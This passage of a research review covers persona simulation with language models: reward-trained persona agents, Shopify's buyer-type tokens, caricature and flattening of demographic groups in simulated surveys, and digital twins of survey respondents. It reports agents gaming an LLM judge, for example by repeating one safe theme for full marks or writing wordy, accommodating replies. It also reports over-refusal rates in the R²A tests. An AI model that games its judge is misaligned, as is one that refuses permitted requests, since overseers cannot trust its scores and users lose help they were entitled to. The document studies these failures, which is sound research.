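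The same judge supplied the reward and the final scores, so the agents may partly have learned to write what this judge scores highly. The test conversations were new but used existing personas, so the results don't show how well the training works for held-out personas. Human raters agreed with the judge on 75% to 90% of prompt-to-line verdicts, depending on the role, which is at least as often as they agreed with each other. But the judge made some basic errors. It had to explain its reasoning and then write YES if a line contradicted the persona. In one student conversation, all five explanations concluded that the line fitted the student's learning style, but three of them ended in YES, so the conversation scored only 0.4. Some of the student's improvement may therefore come from learning to write lines that the judge doesn't wrongly mark as contradictions.

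### Does the reward favour overstatement?

Real people sometimes act out of character, but rewarding an agent for matching its description gives it no incentive to do so. Suppose people with a certain kind of social anxiety turn down 80% of invitations, and the judge counts every acceptance as a contradiction. An agent that refuses with probability $\pi$ earns an average reward of $\pi$, so its best policy is to refuse every time, even though the people it simulates accept 20% of invitations.

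Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which softens this effect but doesn't remove it. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, derive the best policy for a reward of 0 or 1 with such a penalty. If the original model gives the rewarded behaviour a probability $\mu$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the trained model gives it

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}\mu}{e^{1/\beta}\mu + 1 - \mu}.$$

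With $\mu = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, this is 97%. A model that started with the right refusal rate would lose it in training. Learning from real people's choices does not have this effect, because the model then maximises $0.8\log\pi + 0.2\log(1-\pi)$, which is highest at $\pi = 0.8$.

The judge's verdicts on conversations from before the training suggest that the problem occurs in practice. One simulated patient, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his frustration behind jokes and thinks that talking about feelings is a waste of time. After several rounds of gentle questioning, he admitted that he was afraid people would find out he was less put together than he pretended. The judge marked this as a contradiction, though a therapist might call it progress. Another persona, Anaís, studies social work, does yoga, reads Neruda and likes street art and coffee shops. In one conversation,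 all five of her lines were about food or culture bringing people together, and it still got a perfect score, so an agent can get full marks by repeating one safe theme from its description.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of tone or opinion. They didn't compare the trained simulated patients with real ones, so it is unknown how much the simulated patients overstate their conditions. A separate model rated the trained patients' adaptivity at only 40%, but there is no rating from before the training, so the low score can't be attributed to the reward.

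*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared the trained model with people, though not with patients. It put 50 questions each to 63 real people and ten of the model's personas, and most of the questions followed up on earlier answers. The trained agents avoided contradicting themselves 96% of the time, compared with 94% for the people. But the agents gave a substantive answer to only 20% of the questions, while the people did so for 86%. Many of the agents' replies had nothing to do with the question. The reward would not have discouraged this, since the judge was never given what the agent was replying to.

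When Kim and colleagues asked the agents the same basic questions about age, work and family in a new session, only 31% of the answers matched their earlier ones. Five prompted systems scored between 79% and 92%, but they ran on a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the study did not test Llama-3.1-8B without the training. The training may therefore not have caused these failures, but it didn't prevent them, and a low rate of contradiction can hide them.

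### Buyer types learned from clicks

*SimPersona* (Zanjani Foumani, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written description with a summary of behaviour. The researchers, who work at the online-shop software company Shopify, started from clickstreams, the logs of what visitors viewed, searched for, put in the cart and bought. From these they calculated 403 numbers for each buyer in each shop. Sixteen describe habits, such as total time spent and how often a visit led to a purchase, and nearly all the others describe the products involved.

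A neural network condenses the 403 numbers to a list of 96, $z$, and assigns the buyer to the nearest of 256 learned lists $e_1, \dots, e_{256}$:

$$k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert z - e_k \rVert^2.$$

The number $k^*$ is the buyer's type. A second network is trained to reconstruct the original 403 numbers from $e_{k^*}$, so the 256 lists have to retain as much information about the buyers as possible. Training also pulls together buyers who got equally far towards a purchase, liked similar products and browsed in similar ways. It also makes each type predictive of whether a buyer is low, medium or high on purchase intensity, engagement and exploration.

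Each type then becomes a new token in the vocabulary of Qwen3-14B, the language model that operates the shop's website, and this token replaces the persona description in the prompt. A new token has no meaning for the model, so Zanjani Foumani and colleagues first froze the model and trained only the numbers that represent the 256 tokens. The goals in this stage were neutral, such as "You are interested in skirts", so the model had to use the token to predict whether the buyer would buy. In the second stage, they trained the whole model on goals that also said whether to buy or browse. Training everything at once gave about the same average failure rate, but the rate on the worst shop was 71.3%, compared with 28.5% for two-stage training.

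GPT-5 rewrote each recorded buyer session as a goal, Gemini 3 Flash carried out the goal on the live shop, and GPT-5 discarded the failures. The model learned from the remaining runs rather than from the buyers' own clicks. The records determined roughly what happened in each session, but Gemini chose the individual steps, so the agents may have learned some of its browsing habits along with the buyers'.

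### Which shopping habits survive

The test covered 8.37 million real buyers and 42 shops that were not used in training. For each buyer type, the researchers compared how often agents and real buyers added something to the cart and reached checkout. The score for each action is 1 minus the difference between the two rates. Averaged over both actions, agents scored 0.787 against real buyers of their own type and 0.589 against buyers of other types. The 20-point gap shows that the token affects how agents behave, though 0.787 looks less impressive beside 0.589 than it does alone.

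The token didn't always help. For buyers who fill a cart but never start checkout, the checkout score was 0.674 with the right type and 0.755 with the wrong ones. If the real checkout rate for this group is zero, as its definition implies, agents given the right type went to checkout about a third of the time.

Zanjani Foumani and colleagues also tested whether types that were low, medium or high on each habit behaved accordingly in simulation. The table gives the average number or weighted score of relevant actions per session. The last column gives the difference between the low and high types in standard deviations.

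| Habit | Low | Medium | High | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase intensity | 0.06 | 2.94 | 7.25 | 2.80 |
| Engagement | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 0.76 |
| Exploration | 1.34 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 0.10 |

Purchase intensity carried over to the simulation very well. Given the same instruction to buy, agents of medium-intensity types added something to the cart in 29.4% of sessions, and agents of high-intensity types did so in 72.0%. Engagement carried over more weakly, and it had to be measured by the number of actions in the simulation instead of time spent, the measure used in the real data.

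Exploration, meaning how widely a buyer looks around, did not carry over to the agents' behavior. The researchers offer three reasons: real buyers with medium and high exploration differ by only 0.12 events per session, 72% of the types fall in the high group and only 5% in the low one, and an agent told to look for skirts has to search or view something whatever its type. The way they measured exploration may also have contributed. They counted a buyer's sessions with searches or browsing over four months, so someone who came back often would score high even if each visit was narrow, and a single simulated session can't show how often a buyer comes back.

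The method also estimates how common each type is in a shop, the kind of information that Argyle and colleagues had to take from a national survey. But SimPersona uses 256 types for 8.37 million buyers, an average of about 33,000 buyers per type, so it can at best reproduce the behaviour of groups.

### A persona for doing the job well

*R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses a single persona, the "Accountable-Professional", to improve task performance rather than to imitate a real person. This persona asks for missing information, admits when a task is impossible, challenges false premises, and changes position only for good evidence.

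They divide the failures of a persona prompt into two kinds. If a client has supplied everything needed and the agent still asks a question, it has chosen the wrong behaviour. If something is missing and the agent asks about the wrong thing, it has chosen correctly but carried out the choice badly. Let $q$ be the way the agent chooses, $P$ the way it carries out its choices, and $V(q, P)$ the expected success at the task. With stars for the ideal versions, the total loss splits exactly into

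$$V(q^*, P^*) - V(q, P) = \underbrace{V(q^*, P^*) - V(q, P^*)}_{\text{selection gap}} + \underbrace{V(q, P^*) - V(q, P)}_{\text{realization gap}}.$$

Neither gap can be measured directly, because the choice happens inside the model and the ideal versions are unknown. The training reward therefore uses observable substitutes. The agent earns one part of the reward for taking the right kind of action, such as asking or answering. Only if the action was right can it earn the second part, for doing it well.

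Before this stage, the researchers fine-tune the model on texts that describe the professional, explain how the principles apply, and show the principles in complete examples. They then remove the description from the prompt and train with the reward, so the finished agent needs no persona prompt. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B made the right first move on a test of when to ask for clarification.

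| Version | Asked when it should | Answered when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| Persona prompt | 82.2% | 54.5% |
| Task reward only | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Both training stages | 85.1% | 77.3% |

The prompt made the model ask more questions whether or not they were needed. The reward alone made it stop asking, even though the training tasks included cases where asking was correct. Of the twelve test results, the prompt improved six and worsened six, while the full training improved ten. On one test of needless refusals, the fully trained model still did worse than the original, refusing 43.7% of requests compared with 21.5%. The prompted model refused 69.5%.

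Task success is a suitable standard here because the persona consists of good working habits, but it would be the wrong standard for many other personas. Oh and colleagues trained models on mathematics with a reward for correct final answers, and they count it as an improvement when accuracy depends less on the persona. One of their personas is a kindergartener. A model that solved competition problems in that persona would do well by this measure but would imitate a child poorly.

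Their experiments also show that this kind of training can weaken personas in general. On a role-playing test, the model's consistency score fell from 3.19 to 3.06 after ordinary training on mathematics. When they added a randomly chosen persona to each training prompt and kept the reward the same, the score rose to 3.41. Developers can apparently limit this effect by having the model practise in character, even if the reward doesn't depend on the character.

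### Choosing the standard

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared two ways of training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write the next line of everyday conversations. In the first, a judge rewarded replies that resembled the real person's reply in meaning and content. In the second, training raised the probability that the model assigned to the real reply.

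The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model got worse at predicting people. The average log-probability it gave the real replies (higher is better) fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 when the model could reason before replying. Fine-tuning on the real replies raised it to −1.72. Two people chose between model replies and real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the original model's reply 36.5% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 47.25% of the time. They never preferred the judge-trained models' replies, which were wordy and too accommodating.

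Training exploited this judge's preferences even though the judge could see the real reply. A judge with only a persona description has less information. The experiment used no personas and only one small model, which was also the judge, so a stronger judge might do better. But it is good evidence that a rising consistency score doesn't show that an agent is becoming more like a person.

Human records are therefore the best of the three standards for an agent that stands in for real people. They contain the hesitations and lapses that a description leaves out. *TRACER* (2026), for example, compares a trained simulator with real customer-service conversations, in which people make typos, leave sentences unfinished and reveal what they want gradually. The trained simulator matched this behavior more closely than prompted Gemini and Doubao models, which gave too much information at once in roughly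 80% of cases or more.

A fictional character has no human records, so a simulation of one has to be judged against the character's description. Real people whose behaviour nobody has recorded are more difficult. Zhang and colleagues point out that an ordinary user usually has neither a reference profile nor matching behaviour to compare with. SimPersona can't yet simulate buyers at a newly opened shop because it needs their click history. Comparable records for therapy patients are private and much harder to collect, so it is tempting to rely on a written description and a judge, but then nobody can check the result against a patient.

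## Recognisable but wrong: exaggerated and flattened groups

National surveys record the answers of thousands of people of each sex, race, party and level of education, so researchers can compare simulated groups with real ones. These comparisons show that an agent can make its persona obvious and still misrepresent the people that persona describes. Simulated groups may differ from each other more than the real groups do, which is exaggeration. Members of a simulated group may also differ from each other less than the real members do, which is flattening.

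A simulation can exaggerate and flatten groups at the same time. In the invented example below, two groups of equal size answer a question on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Respondents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 3.15 | 1.19 |
| Real group B | 15% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 2.85 | 1.19 |
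| Simulated group A | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 3.90 | 0.54 |
| Simulated group B | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 2.10 | 0.54 |

The gap between the group means grows from 0.3 for the people to 1.8 for the agents, and the spread within each group falls by more than half. A reader can name the right group from one answer 55% of the time for the people and 90% of the time for the agents. As in the earlier 60/40 example, the totals still match, with an overall mean of 3.0 for both the people and the agents.

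A common summary of such differences is $\eta^2$ (eta squared), the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups. For two equal groups whose means lie a distance $d$ on either side of the overall mean, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each group,

$$\eta^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

$\eta^2$ is 1.6% for the people and 74% for the agents. Either a wider gap between groups or a narrower spread within them raises it. The agents' narrow spread alone would bring it to 7%, and their wide gap alone would bring it to 36%. A high $\eta^2$ therefore shows that group membership predicts answers too well, but not which distortion is responsible. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found signs of both distortions. Its synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously.

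### When the persona crowds out the topic

Many simulated people answer in free text, which can't be averaged like ratings on a scale. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced a way to measure caricature in such text. It defines a caricature as a depiction that exaggerates a subject's defining features in a way that makes the subject easier to identify. By this definition, a high score on an identifiability test can be a sign of caricature.

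The method compares three sets of 100 texts. To test how GPT-4 portrays a nonbinary person discussing computers, for example, the researchers have it write about computers as a nonbinary person, about computers as an unspecified "person", and as a nonbinary person with no assigned topic.

The first test is for individuation, or whether the persona makes any visible difference. A classifier learns from 80% of the texts to tell the nonbinary person's comments on computers from the unspecified person's, then sorts the remaining 20%. If it does no better than chance, the portrayal can't be a caricature.

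Otherwise, the researchers measure exaggeration. They find the words that are significantly more common in the persona's texts without a topic than in the unspecified person's texts about computers, and vice versa. They average the vectors for each list of words and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction $V$ that runs from the topic towards the persona. If $c$ is a set's average cosine similarity to $V$, the score is

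$$\frac{c_{\text{persona and topic}} - c_{\text{topic only}}}{c_{\text{persona only}} - c_{\text{topic only}}}.$$

The score is 0 if the nonbinary person discusses computers as anyone would, and 1 if the text reads as though no topic had been given. For example, similarities of −0.2 for the topic alone, 0.3 for the persona alone and 0.1 for the two together would give a score of 0.6.

GPT-4's simulated nonbinary person tended to turn from computers to identity and LGBTQ+ activism, while its simulated person with no specified identity discussed computers. Cheng and colleagues found that political groups and marginalised racial and ethnic groups were most susceptible to caricature, and that general, uncontroversial topics made caricature more likely. A broad topic gives the model little to discuss, which may leave more room for the persona.

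All three sets of text come from the model, so the score measures only how far the persona displaces the topic. Finding out how much real nonbinary people would have said about their identity requires asking them.

### A group as outsiders imagine it

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, ran studies with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability, and combinations of race and gender. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four language models, including GPT-4, answered with the same identities in their prompts. For each identity, the researchers collected 100 free-text responses from members, 100 from imitators, and 100 from each model.

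They then tested whether the model's answers were closer to the members' own answers or to the outsiders' imitations. One of their six measures turned each answer into a vector and compared its distance to the nearest answer from each set. With four models and six measures, each question gave 24 comparisons. For three identities, the table shows how many of these comparisons found the model significantly closer to the outsiders. One question asked what life is like as a member of the group. Two others were about subjects where identity is relevant, such as immigration.

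| Persona | Life as a member (of 24) | Two related subjects (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

The six measures use the same answers, so the 24 or 48 confirmations are not independent. Results also varied with the question. The models showed no such bias towards outsiders when judging whether a message was offensive, because identity made little difference to anyone's answer.

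GPT-4's portrayal of a group can resemble how outsiders imagine that group. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it described its views as "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". A sighted person might imagine that blindness affects someone's politics this way, but most sighted people don't base their own views on immigration on what they have seen at the border.

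Wang and colleagues measured flattening by comparing the variety in the 100 answers from each source, using measures such as the share of distinct phrases and the number of different positions. The models gave less varied answers than the people. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, reduced the problem but did not remove it. The models date from 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones, but later studies have found similar distortions.

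### Less accurate than the survey average

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, posted December 2026) is the broadest of these studies. It tested three leading language models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Personas defined groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, and the study compared each simulated group's answers with the real group's.

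The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Across all questions, errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely matched the survey on which groups differed most. They also disagreed with each other, sometimes distorting the same group in different ways on the same question.

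It takes surprisingly little error for a persona to do more harm than good. Suppose that a model gets the overall average right. Let $\sigma_d$ be the spread of the real groups' differences from that average, $\sigma_m$ the spread of the simulated groups' differences, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. The model's mean squared error across groups is

$$\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_d^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_d,$$

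while giving everyone the average has an error of $\sigma_d^2$. The model therefore does better only if $\sigma_m/\sigma_d < 2\rho$. If it had the pattern of differences exactly right ($\rho = 1$), it could exaggerate them up to twofold and still beat the average. With a correlation of 0.3, it would have to shrink them to less than 0.6 of their real size. Ratto's finding that models rarely reproduce which groups differ most suggests a low correlation, so even differences of a realistic size could lose to the average.

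*Population Fidelity* (2026) also found that models get the average roughly right but misrepresent how groups differ. Its baseline, which ignores demographics, matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of 164 combinations of model run and prompting mode. On scales where 1 is a perfect match, the median score was 0.832 for accuracy and 0.060 for the structure of the differences between groups. A high accuracy score can therefore come almost entirely from staying near the average.

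These baselines have an unfair advantage because they take the correct average from the survey itself, so a researcher who hasn't run the survey can't use them. But they show that, even when the average is known, the group differences that models predict usually make an estimate worse.

The language models may not be the only cause of the larger errors for disadvantaged groups. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) predicted individual opinions and was less accurate for racial minorities, people of low socioeconomic status and people without a party. A statistical method without a language model showed similar gaps, which suggests that these people's opinions are harder to predict from one another. This doesn't fully explain Ratto's result, since a group's average can be stable even if its members are unpredictable. Smith found especially large errors for Republicans as well as Black adults, so the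 problem isn't limited to disadvantaged groups.

### Understated in one study, exaggerated in another

Two results reported in October 2026 appear to contradict each other. The first comes from Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy on user experience (UX), the field that studies how people use products. Its *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* compared 604 technology and design professionals with 120 synthetic ones from a commercial platform. Both groups were asked which field someone works in if they turn insights about people's needs into product recommendations. A UX term appeared in 84% of the synthetic answers and about 70% of the human ones.

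An AI-written article, Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), reports that the study's synthetic respondents used about a dozen labels, while the people used more than 50. Some of that difference comes from sample size, since 120 people would also use fewer labels than 604. The difference among product managers is more informative, with 93% of the synthetic ones using a UX term, compared with 44% of the real ones. Real product managers were 26 points below the overall human figure, while synthetic ones were 9 points above the overall synthetic figure, so the simulation reversed the gap between product managers and respondents overall and made it smaller.

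The same article reported the opposite result from *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). They gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. For each question, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest shares. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one in the US survey and 2.5 times in the world survey. Across all four models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times the real gap.

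Some cases were extreme. Between 13% and 24% of real Americans have a great deal of confidence in banks, depending on their political views. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers to this question, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. In the world survey, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for everyone, while the simulated groups differed by 74 points.

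The medians probably overstate the typical exaggeration. Chen and colleagues calculated the real figures from the full surveys but the simulated figures from about 100 respondents per question. In small groups, chance pushes some shares up and others down, which widens the gap between the highest and lowest and raises $\eta^2$. If political views had no effect, 100 answers sorted into seven political groups would still give an $\eta^2$ of about 6% on average. In the US survey, the models' median excess over the real $\eta^2$ was between 3 and 10 points, so much of it could be noise. Noise can't explain the results for banks or government responsibility. Drawing 100 real people per question from the same surveys and analysing their answers the same way would show how much of the remaining exaggeration is noise.

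Even with this correction, the two studies need not conflict. One asked an open question about job titles, while the other mostly asked fixed-option questions about social attitudes, and their personas emphasised different attributes. Both results could also arise if a model always gives the most common answer in a group. If 60% of one group and 40% of another say yes, the simulated figures are 100% and 0%, and a gap of 20 points becomes 100. If 90% and 60% say yes, both figures become 100% and the gap disappears. In the job-title study, the same tendency would draw every profession towards "UX", the dominant label.

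Li (2025) proposes a reason for such a habit. GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models gave far too uniform answers to survey questions on abortion and unauthorised immigration, which Li attributes to a preference for accuracy. For a group that splits 60/40, always giving the majority answer is right 60% of the time, while reproducing the split at random is right only 52% of the time. But the habit can't explain every error. On a yes-or-no question, always giving the majority answer can erase a difference between two groups but can't reverse it, and both Ratto's study and the product managers' answers include errors in the pattern of differences.

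*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that one model can err in both directions. It tested four models on two sets of questions, using several kinds of persona. With one kind, simulated countries differed from each other less than real ones in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. With another, labelled "Cultural", they differed more in all eight. The direction of the error therefore depends on the kind of persona as well as on the model and the question.

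### Why groups come out wrong

Wang and colleagues trace the misportrayal to the training text. Writers rarely state their own race or disability, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often appears in text by people who are not blind. A model prompted with this phrase may continue with what others say about the group. This would explain why White people, who seldom remark on their own race, were among the most misportrayed in answers about life as a member of their group.

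To test this explanation, the researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because people's names often appear alongside text they wrote. For Black men and women, this often moved answers closer to what members of the group had said, though not all the way. The result supports the explanation, but using names both gave the model a better link to members' own writing and stopped presenting race as the important fact about the person, so either change could have affected the answers.

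Gaps in the training text may matter as much as text written by outsiders. *DOCKET* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce different stakeholders' public comments on proposed US regulations. Telling a model whom to speak for made very little difference, and the models' output agreed most with comments from government and industry, which use the same formal language. The study suggests that personas have more effect on survey questions because the training text contains more realistic examples of these groups in that setting. If so, the same model could exaggerate a group in settings where the training text contains many opinions attributed to that group, and ignore the group's concerns where it contains few.

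Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting likely text. That argument is weaker, because this objective favours matching the real frequencies, as in the example of the declined invitations, and so doesn't push a model to drop minority answers. Assistant training is a more plausible cause, because it rewards particular answers and gives every persona the same agreeable character to start from. All four of their models had some training as chat assistants, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages. Assistant training alone wouldn't explain exaggeration, since a shared character should make groups more alike.

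Asking a model for the probability of each answer can restore much of the variety missing from single answers without correcting the differences between groups. In Chen and colleagues' US test, two runs of Sonnet with the same profile and question gave different answers only 1.1% of the time, so simulated people with the same profile were almost identical. When the prompt asked for probabilities instead, the overall distribution came much closer to the real one, with the distance between them falling from 0.082 to 0.017, where 0 is a perfect match. The model apparently had some information about the variety of opinion that didn't show in its single answers. But its median excess in $\eta^2$ was no smaller, at 10 points compared with 8 for single answers.

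Adding more models to a study may not restore the missing variety. HumanLM's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* reports that real responses cover a much wider range than those of language models, which converge on a shared region.

The remaining explanation is that the prompt makes one attribute too prominent. People can answer a question about banks without thinking about their sex or ethnicity. A persona prompt states these facts immediately before the question, and Chen and colleagues' prompt told the model to predict the answer "based only on this profile". The model may reasonably treat the profile as a clue to the answer. In *Unequal Voices* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B described a man's job in ordinary terms, but when the man was queer, it focused on how diverse and inclusive the job was.

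The contrast between kinds of persona in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* is good evidence for this explanation, because the models and questions stayed the same. If the "Cultural" personas emphasised a respondent's culture, as their label suggests, that emphasis was enough to turn understatement into exaggeration. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) also fits the explanation. It compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes and found that the simulated people's attitudes were much more strongly correlated with one another than real people's. A model that derives each opinion from the same few labels would produce this pattern.

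*Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of what happens when researchers give a model demographic information, suggests a more direct test, which is to measure how much of the human variation the profile explains on each question and check whether the models' errors vary with that share. If prominence is the cause, exaggeration should be worst where the profile explains little, as with confidence in banks. Until someone runs that test across many questions, prominence is the best-supported cause of exaggeration, while text written by outsiders better explains why the exaggerated features are sometimes the wrong ones.

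### Harm to the people described

Ratto found that on some questions the models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. A health department relying on such answers could conclude that poor and rich patients find a doctor equally easily, and see no reason to open a clinic. It might also design separate campaigns for groups whose attitudes hardly differ. Ratto warns of significant harm in policy design and in health and employment counselling, where errors would most hurt groups that already have less.

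Even an accurate prediction of their answers would not give marginalised people a say. Wang and colleagues connect simulation with a long history of outsiders speaking for marginalised groups. In debates about autism, caretakers and relatives have often argued for medical treatment, while autistic people's preference for accommodation and less stigma received less attention. Some researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people. A model repeats this mistake when it answers the way a sighted person imagines a blind person would, and its answer looks as though it came from a blind participant.

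Cheng and colleagues point out that a one-dimensional description of a group can be harmful even when it is positive, and they cite work that links ignoring the diversity within groups to medical misdiagnosis. If every simulated nonbinary person talks about activism, a company can't use them to find out what nonbinary customers need from a laptop.

So far, the evidence for harm consists mainly of measured errors and historical parallels. None of these studies followed a decision based on simulated respondents to see how it affected the people concerned. *Necessary for What?* acknowledges this gap and argues that researchers should work with the groups described to study which errors matter. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be worthwhile for a pilot study, or where the questions would distress real participants, provided that it supplements people's own accounts and doesn't replace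 them.

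## Does a detailed profile reproduce the individual?

A digital twin's prompt gives much more detail about a person than age, race and party, such as hundreds of survey answers or the transcript of a long interview. Because each twin is based on a real person, researchers can ask both the same new question and compare their answers.

### How much a profile can determine

As the two Maras showed, an agent can't reproduce differences that its profile leaves out. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) estimated how much a simple profile does determine. They took ten collections of short texts that people had rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, and for each fitted a regression that predicts the ratings from facts about the raters, such as age and sex. The regression's $R^2$, which is the share of the variation in ratings that those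 facts account for (much like $\eta^2$ for groups), was below 5% in seven of the collections and never above 10.6%. Two people with the same profile could therefore disagree about a text almost as much as two people chosen at random.

Votes were far more predictable. For the 2012 US presidential election, $R^2$ was 71.9%, with a fuller profile that also covered attitudes and behaviour.

Hu and Collier then had language models predict how 600 people answered 21 election-survey questions, using profiles of two lengths. One of the best models, Tulu-2-70b-dpo, explained about 81% of the variation that the regression explained. But where the regression explained less than 10% of the variation, the models' predictions often explained none.

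Those models are now old, but the regression figures don't depend on any language model. The figures aren't a strict limit, because the regression ignored combinations of traits and most of the profiles lacked personality and moral beliefs. Hu and Collier suggest that personality and moral beliefs could explain some of the remaining variation. Digital twins test that suggestion, because their profiles include this kind of information.

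### What the 85% figure means

Park, who had led the Smallville simulation, later built twins of real people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, following a script by sociologists that covered topics from the person's life story to their views on race and policing. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To question a twin, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate the person, and added the question.

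The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, then answered them again two weeks later. The twins matched the first set of answers 68.85% of the time, and the participants matched their own first answers 81.25% of the time. The researchers divided one by the other:

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{twin's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with themselves}} = \frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85.$$

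The score divides a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency over two weeks, because nobody can expect a twin to predict an answer that the person would change in that time. The often-quoted 85% is this ratio, and the twins got nearly a third of the answers wrong. Twins that had only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same measure.

A simulated twin can match a person's answers more often than the person matches their own earlier answers, so self-agreement isn't a true ceiling on accuracy. Suppose someone says yes to a question 80% of the time, depending on mood. Two independent answers from this person agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, while a twin that always says yes is right 80% of the time. Dividing the twin's accuracy by the person's self-agreement gives a normalized accuracy of $0.8/0.68 \approx 1.18$.

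Answers that anyone could guess also raise the ratio. The study's November 2026 revision makes it possible to calculate by how much. Park and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. They also built twins from the participants' other survey answers, with and without the interviews. The table adds two calculations to their raw results: the ratio, and how much of the gap between guessing the most common answer and the human retest each method closes.

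| Method | Raw accuracy | Ratio to retest | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Giving the same answers for all 1,052 people would score 0.75. Adding demographics barely raised that score, while adding the interviews and surveys raised it a lot. This comparison is better evidence for detailed profiles than the 85% figure.

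Some of the gain came from answers already in the transcript. Park and colleagues report that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. Very long interviews may not be necessary, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

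Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They collected the data and did the first analyses before then, but the revisions came afterwards. The interviews remain private to protect the participants, so outsiders can't rebuild the interview-based twins.

### A public set of twins

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, created a dataset that anyone can use. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans completed four online surveys that took about two and a half hours in total. The first three contained 500 questions:

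- 14 on demographics;
- 279 on personality;
- 85 on cognitive ability;
- 34 on economic preferences, such as patience and attitude to risk;
- 48 from classic experiments on biases in judgment;
- 40 on whether to buy a product at a given price.

The fourth survey repeated the experiments and the pricing questions, which gave a retest score. For each twin, the researchers held back 88 questions, put one person's other questions and answers into the prompt as plain text, and then asked the model the 88 questions.

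The twins were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% for the people themselves when retested and 59.2% for random answers. Dividing the twins' accuracy by the retest accuracy gives about 0.88, but random answers would get 0.72. The twins covered 56% of the gap between random answers and the retest. A dozen variations, including other models, summaries in place of full answers, and fine-tuning, all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

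The twins tended to differ from people by giving the correct or lower-risk answer. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, so a misleading figure earlier in the question didn't affect them, though it does affect people. Another question offered a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did.

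### Nineteen new studies

Classic experiments are a lenient test, because a model's training data may include descriptions of them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), several of whom had helped create the Twin-2K-500 dataset, therefore invited its participants back for 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They registered the studies and 164 outcomes in advance. The topics included hiring by algorithm, online privacy, sharing misinformation, luxury goods and green energy, and 1,784 people took part in at least one study. The researchers then put the same questions to each person's twin, which was GPT-4.1 given that person's full profile of about 500 answers.

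The researchers used two main measures. If person $i$ gives the answer $h_i$ and the twin gives $t_i$, then for $n$ people

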